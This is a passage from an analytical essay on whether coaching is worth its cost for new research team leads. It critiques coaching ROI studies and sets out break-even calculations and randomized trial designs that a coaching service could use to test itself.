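Coaching can also make someone feel more capable at her job without making her better at it, as the study of 469 managers who received 360-degree feedback suggested. This becomes harmful if a lead stops looking for help or takes on a larger team because she believes she has solved a problem that her staff still have.

Many coaches in *Exploring identity in coaching*, a study of coaching that deals with a person's sense of who they are, at first saw little risk in this work. After discussing it, the coaches mentioned sudden insights, temporary elation, clouded judgment and an inflated idea of one's potential. For example, a researcher who leaves a session convinced that she is "really a founder" could resign the next morning. The study reports coaches' concerns but doesn't show how often anyone acts on such a feeling.

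Coaches have little reason to question a client's enthusiasm, since satisfied clients renew and recommend them. They also may not be trained to look for side effects. Schermuly and Graßmann cite a review of 33 German coach training courses, none of which covered the topic. A lead can protect herself by waiting two weeks before acting on any large decision from a session, and by asking one or two people on her team every month whether the behaviour she is working on has changed.

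## When is coaching worth its cost for a new team lead, and how could a service test itself?

Even coaching that does no harm takes money and time that a team lead could have spent on something else. Coaching companies often justify the expense with a return on investment (ROI), which is the benefit minus the cost, as a percentage of the cost. Published figures reach several hundred per cent, but they depend on coachees' guesses about how much coaching helped them.

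### How a guess becomes 529%

The best-known figure comes from Merrill Anderson's *Executive Briefing* (2001), a four-page summary of a study at a Fortune 500 company. Anderson ran MetrixGlobal, a consultancy that also sold leadership coaching. According to the original version of the briefing, Pyramid Resource Group, which supplied the coaches, had helped commission the study.

MetrixGlobal sent a questionnaire to 43 people, mostly middle managers, and phoned the 30 who replied. Eighteen of them could name a financial benefit. Anderson rightly compared the benefits with the cost of coaching all 43, but the briefing gives neither the total cost nor the total benefit. A 529% return means the benefit was 6.29 times the cost. If coaching had cost $10,000 per person, those 18 people would have had to credit it with benefits of about $150,000 each, on average.

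The same people also received group mentoring, attended a leadership workshop and worked on strategic projects, and their employer had picked them as future leaders. In a questionnaire and a phone call, these people had to separate the effect of coaching from these other influences.

The 529% figure leaves out the benefit of keeping staff, while the 788% figure includes it. American University's *The ROI of Executive Coaching* cites the 788% figure as evidence that coaching is "proven", without mentioning how few people it came from.

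ROI Institute's *Measuring ROI in Business Coaching* (2021) sets out every step of a similar calculation, for 25 executives at a hotel company. Each executive worked on up to three business measures, and the evaluators used this formula for each:

counted benefit = annual value of the improvement × share credited to coaching × confidence in that share

The executives supplied the last two numbers themselves. For one of them, the calculation went like this:

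- Annual staff turnover in her department fell from 28% to 17%, or four fewer departures a year.
- The company's standard cost for replacing someone was 1.3 times their salary, which made the improvement worth $215,000.
- She listed growth opportunities and changes in the job market as other possible causes, but credited coaching with 75%.
- She was 90% confident, so the counted benefit was $215,000 × 0.75 × 0.90, or $145,125.

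All the counted benefits came to $1,861,158 and the costs to $579,800, so the ROI was 221%.

The 75% is a guess. If she had said 25%, the benefit would have been $48,375, and no company record could show which answer was closer. Multiplying by her confidence makes the result smaller but not more accurate, because people can be 90% sure and wrong. The improvement itself may also have been luck, because the evaluation ran from January to July, and four fewer departures a year means about two fewer people left in that time.

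A less obvious problem is that all 22 executives listed in the case had a gain on their first measure. Counting only gains would show a benefit even if coaching did nothing. If the yearly change in departures from each executive's team were random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two, counting falls as gains and rises as zero would give an average "gain" of 0.8 departures per executive. At $50,000 a departure, that is about $1 million for 25 executives.

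ROI Institute acknowledges that control groups are more credible but considered them unsuitable here. It defends the estimates partly by arguing that the executives "had no reason to be biased in their input". But people who have spent months on something usually want it to have been worthwhile, which could bias their estimates.

The ROI depends much less on the costs than on how much credit coaching gets for the benefits. The case includes only $9,200 for the executives' time, or $368 each. Counting 12 hours each at $150 would reduce the ROI from 221% to 202%. If coaching deserved only a third of the credit the executives gave it, the ROI would fall from 221% to 7%.

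Some evaluators try to be cautious by reducing their estimates of the benefits. *Business impact of executive coaching*, a study at the consultancy Booz Allen, left out some extreme values of more than half a million dollars each, halved the rest, and still arrived at a return on investment (ROI) of 689%. Halving is arbitrary, though, and would not be enough if most of the improvement would have happened without coaching. De Meuse and colleagues, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of executive coaching*, question whether ROI figures are true or useful, and a buyer can safely ignore them.

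### The hours that coaching has to save

It is more useful to ask how much a lead would have to gain for coaching to pay for itself. Take eight one-hour sessions at $300 each, plus four hours of preparation and follow-up. The fee is $2,400. If an hour of the lead's time is worth $150, her 12 hours cost another $1,800, for a total of $4,200. In hours:

hours to gain = hours spent + fee / value of an hour = 12 + 2,400 / 150 = 28

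That is 2.8% of her time over six months (about 1,000 working hours), or just over an hour a week. The table changes one assumption at a time, except where noted.

| Assumption | Hours to gain | Share of working time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base case | 28 | 2.8% |
| Free coaching | 12 | 1.2% |
| $500 a session | 39 | 3.9% |
| Her time is worth $75 an hour | 44 | 4.4% |
| Her time is worth $300 an hour | 20 | 2.0% |
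| Four sessions, six hours in total | 14 | 1.4% |
| $15,000 corporate package | 112 | 11.2% |
| Benefit lasts three months | 28 | 5.6% |
| Benefit lasts a year | 28 | 1.4% |

How long the benefit lasts matters as much as the price, but we know much less about it. When coaches in this community surveyed their clients, a typical client believed that coaching had increased her output by 5% to 12%. If the true gain were half that, 2.5% to 6%, and lasted six months, coaching in the base case would roughly pay for itself at the low end and comfortably do so at the high end, but the corporate package would not be worth its price.

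A lead also affects other people's work. If she has six team members whose time is worth $100 an hour, the whole team's time over six months is worth $750,000. Coaching pays for itself if it makes the team 0.6% more productive. Preventing a resignation could be worth even more. At the hotel company's figure of 1.3 times salary, replacing a researcher who earns $150,000 costs $195,000, so coaching would break even if it prevented one departure for every 46 leads coached. If replacement costs only half a salary, coaching would have to prevent one departure for every 18 leads.

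These low thresholds are a reason to try coaching, but they offer little reassurance, because almost any change that might improve a team by 0.6%, such as a better meeting room, would also meet them. If coaching instead makes the team 0.6% worse, for instance by steering the lead towards a weaker project, the loss equals the full cost of the coaching.

### Why an effect size doesn't give the answer

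It would be convenient to take an effect from the trials, such as 0.25 standard deviations in colleagues' ratings, and convert it into hours. That requires two more numbers. We would need to know how much output varies between leads, and how much output changes when ratings do:

gain in output = effect on ratings × link between ratings and output × standard deviation of output

Suppose the standard deviation of output between leads is 20% of the average. If ratings tracked output perfectly (a link of 1), an effect of 0.25 would mean 5% more output. With a link of 0.3, it would mean 1.5%. If coaching makes a lead more pleasant to work for without changing what the team produces, the link and the gain are both zero. The break-even point of 2.8% is near the middle of this range of 0 to 5%.

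Measuring the correlation between ratings and output wouldn't fully solve the problem. Good researchers may get high ratings partly because their projects succeed, in which case raising the ratings through coaching would not make the projects succeed. Converting lower stress or greater confidence into extra hours is even more speculative. A lead may reasonably pay for less stress, but she should count it as a benefit in itself, not as extra hours.

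### What else the money could buy

Breaking even isn't enough if the same money would do more elsewhere. The obvious alternative is management training, which has more research behind it. *Leadership Training Design, Delivery, and Implementation* (Lacerenza et al., 2017) pooled 335 samples of employees and found average effects of 0.73 on learning, 0.82 on behaviour at work (called transfer) and 0.72 on results.

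These figures aren't comparable with the much lower effect of 0.29 based on reports from colleagues and assessors in coaching trials. The training analysis was not limited to randomised trials, and its figures appear to include a correction for measurement error, which makes effects larger. Meta-analyses in this field have long differed in the study designs they include. The supplement by Lacerenza and colleagues lists an early one that accepted only studies with separate groups and a later one that analysed each design separately. A UK review by the CIPD (2023), the professional body for human resources, accepted longitudinal as well as controlled studies and included 43 on leadership training.

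*Comparing the Effectiveness of Individual Coaching, Self-Coaching, and Group Training* is the only direct comparison covered so far. Its participants were students who procrastinated, so it can't establish which of these options a team lead should choose.

In the training analysis, training worked better when it began with an assessment of what people needed, gave them feedback, included practice, and was spread over several sessions. Coaching usually has most of these features. A lead who has never run a one-to-one or a hiring round probably needs the content of a course first, and a course with several short sessions is a better choice than a two-day lecture. The fee is often the smaller part of the cost. If 12 leads share a $10,000 course that takes 16 hours, each lead's share of the fee is about $830, while their time is worth $2,400 at $150 an hour.

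If an experienced research lead's time is worth $300 an hour, eight hours of her advice cost $2,400, the same as the coach, even if nobody is billed for it. Experienced leads' time is also the scarcest resource in AI safety. It is best to save it for questions that a coach can't answer, such as whether a research direction is failing. It is also best to choose the adviser carefully, since the Indian founders' experiment suggests that an adviser's own management habits matter.

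The best evidence on practical help comes from small firms in Nigeria. In *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur*, Stephen Anderson and David McKenzie (2022) tested whether owners should learn finance and marketing or get someone else to do them. They randomly assigned 753 firms with 2 to 15 workers to one of four kinds of support or to a control group, according to the World Bank's *Teach a man to fish and maybe he'll catch something*.

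| Support | Cost per firm | Result after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training: 25 hours online and 12 days in person | $2,000 | No significant change in business practices |
| Consulting: 88 hours over six to nine months | $4,000 | Better practices; higher sales, profits and employment |
| Subsidy to hire a finance or marketing worker | About $2,000 | Better practices; effect on growth unclear |
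| Subsidy to outsource finance or marketing | About $2,000 | Better practices; higher sales, profits and employment |

Outsourcing raised monthly profits by about $98 for firms that had been making about $1,000, so it would repay its full cost in under two years. The firms kept at least a third of the specialists after the subsidy ended, which suggests the owners found them worth paying for.

Safety teams differ from Nigerian hotels and building firms, and a lead can't outsource difficult conversations, but many new leads lose hours to travel bookings, contracts and recruitment emails that an assistant could handle. At $50 an hour, $2,400 buys 48 hours of an assistant's time. If each of those hours saves the lead 40 minutes, she gains 32 hours, or 28 after spending four hours explaining the work. Those 28 hours are worth $4,200, which is $1,800 more than the fee. Coaching would have to gain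 her 40 hours to leave her equally well off. A lead whose main problem is too much administration would therefore do better to hire an assistant before a coach.

### Why one service can't run a conclusive trial

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about:

people per group = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

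To detect the average effect of 0.59 that de Haan and Nilsson found, a trial needs about 45 people in each group. To detect the effect of 0.29 found in ratings by colleagues and assessors, it needs 187 in each group, or 374 leads in total. That is more than the 100 to 250 extra managers that AI safety might need to manage everyone who finishes a research fellowship in 2026. A coach who takes on 20 new leads a year would need almost 19 years to reach 374.

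Even well-funded projects can end up with smaller samples than planned. Anderson and McKenzie planned for 2,000 firms, with 400 in each group, but delays in the government programme left them with about 150 per group.

Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that advises people who want to help animals, ran a preregistered trial of one-hour careers calls that was closer to what a small service could do. It invited 68 of its 134 applicants, chosen at random, and turned the rest away. Six months later, the invited group reported more career-related steps, such as finding a new role, and a higher expected impact. With groups of this size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.48 standard deviations if everyone answered the follow-up survey.

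Fewer people in the control group than in the invited group answered the final survey, so the people left in each may have differed. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods, the effects were of similar size but none was significant. The charity also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn, which doesn't depend on survey responses, and found promising results. One commenter suggested repeating the LinkedIn check with a rater who doesn't know who had a call, and paying people well to complete the final survey. A coaching service could do both.

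### Getting more out of fewer leads

Most coaches can start only a few clients at a time, so they can choose at random who goes first. Each time four new leads apply, the service could draw two names to start now and two to start in four months. Everyone completes the same surveys on the same dates, and the comparison ends when the second pair starts. The coach should take urgent cases immediately and leave them out of the trial, but must decide who is urgent before the draw. The main drawback is that the trial can't measure benefits beyond four months, because the second pair has started coaching by then.

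Repeated surveys help more than most people expect. A single rating reflects how the lead usually behaves and also what happened that week, and averaging several removes much of the second part. The number of people needed shrinks by a factor k:

k = (1 + (m − 1)r) / m − b × r² / (1 + (b − 1)r)

Here b is the number of surveys before coaching, m is the number afterwards, and r is the correlation between any two surveys of the same lead. De Vaan and colleagues assume an r of 0.5 in their trial of human and AI coaches. With that value and a true effect of 0.29:

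| Surveys before | Surveys after | k | Leads per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 187 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 140 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.42 | 78 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 62 |

The design in the last row needs a third as many team leads as the one in the first. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the benefit is the same at all three later surveys and that people keep answering. Surveys a week apart would pick up the same good or bad mood, so a month between them is better.

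That still leaves 124 leads, which is too many for one service, but five services with 13 new leads a year each would reach that number in about two years. They would have to use the same questions and dates, and randomize the starting order separately within each service, so that an unusually good coach has clients in both groups. Someone independent should hold the data, because coaches are unlikely to join if a competitor can see their results. Services for other kinds of research leads could also take part.

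Agreeing on the questions may be the hardest step. De Haan and Nilsson found no outcome measure used throughout the coaching literature. A group of services could quickly agree on a shared set of questions if each were willing to give up its own questionnaire.

Before the first draw, the services should publicly register their main outcome, when they will measure it, how many leads they aim to recruit and how they will analyse the results. They can still change these plans if they disclose the changes publicly. De Vaan and colleagues, for instance, say they will register any second site separately.

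### What to measure

Anonymous ratings by team members are the best main outcome. Team members should rate statements about things they can see, such as "In the past month, my lead gave me feedback that helped me do my work". The independent data-holder should collect the answers and give the lead and coach only averages, and only if at least four people replied. Smaller teams could contribute to the trial without getting any results back. Written comments are risky because colleagues recognise each other's writing.

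A service can test itself with fewer leads if it asks the whole team to rate each lead. If two members' ratings of the same lead correlate at 0.3, a true effect of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.22 when only one person rates each lead, and a simple trial would need about 330 leads per group. With the average of five people's ratings, the measured effect is 0.33 and the trial needs about 144 per group. Finding four more raters per team is much easier than finding about 370 more leads across the two groups.

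Team members will often know that their lead has a coach, especially if she has told them what she is working on. The final survey can ask whether they knew, so the researchers can check whether those who knew gave higher ratings.

Retention is easy to record. The service can ask the employer how many people left and whether the team wanted them to stay, since a departure after a long-overdue conversation may be good for everyone. But even a pooled trial of 124 leads would probably be too small to detect a realistic effect on departures.

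A calendar is a better record of time use than a client's memory. The service could compare two ordinary weeks before coaching with two at the end, counting the hours the lead spent in one-to-ones, in uninterrupted blocks of research, and on tasks she had meant to delegate. This would show whether she changed how she works, but not whether the change was good, since a lead can free up hours by neglecting her team.

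None of these measures covers the quality of research decisions. To test that, each lead could write a two-page plan for her team's next three months, before coaching and again at the end. Two senior researchers would then grade the plans without knowing who wrote them, when, or whether the writer had a coach. Anderson and McKenzie had scorers judge firms' websites and social media pages in this way.

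In a small field, judges may recognise a project even without names. The service should leave out judges who know the team and ask the others to guess which plans came from coached leads. Judging also takes time that the field lacks. For 20 leads with two plans each, two judges each spending half an hour per plan would need 40 hours in total. Grading only the later plans would halve this but make the results somewhat less precise.

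### What 20 clients can show

With ten leads in each group and one survey, a trial has 80% power only for an effect of about 1.25 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.29, the trial has about a one in ten chance of producing a significant result. If a service observed an effect of 0.29, its confidence interval would run from about −0.6 to 1.2. The service could not honestly advertise on that basis that coaching works, and a disappointing result wouldn't be a good reason to close.

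Twenty clients are enough to detect large changes in what leads do. If nine of the ten coached leads hold regular one-to-ones by the end, compared with three of the ten still waiting for coaching, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.02). If most clients want to hold such meetings and the coach finds no difference at all between the groups, something is wrong with the sessions.

They can also reveal common problems. If 10% of clients have a particular bad experience, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will. But if nobody reports serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

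The most valuable practical result may be learning whether leads accept a random starting date, whether their teams answer three surveys in a row, and how much the ratings vary. A joint trial needs this information, although 20 clients give only rough estimates. If 16 of 20 teams reply, the long-run response rate could be between about 58% and 92%. If the measured correlation between two surveys is 0.5, the true value could be between 0.1 and 0.8.

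Whatever the result, the service should publish the size of each group and its averages and standard deviations before and after coaching, so that a later meta-analysis can include these 20 leads. De Haan and Nilsson had to write to the researchers behind 11 of their sources because the published papers lacked usable figures.
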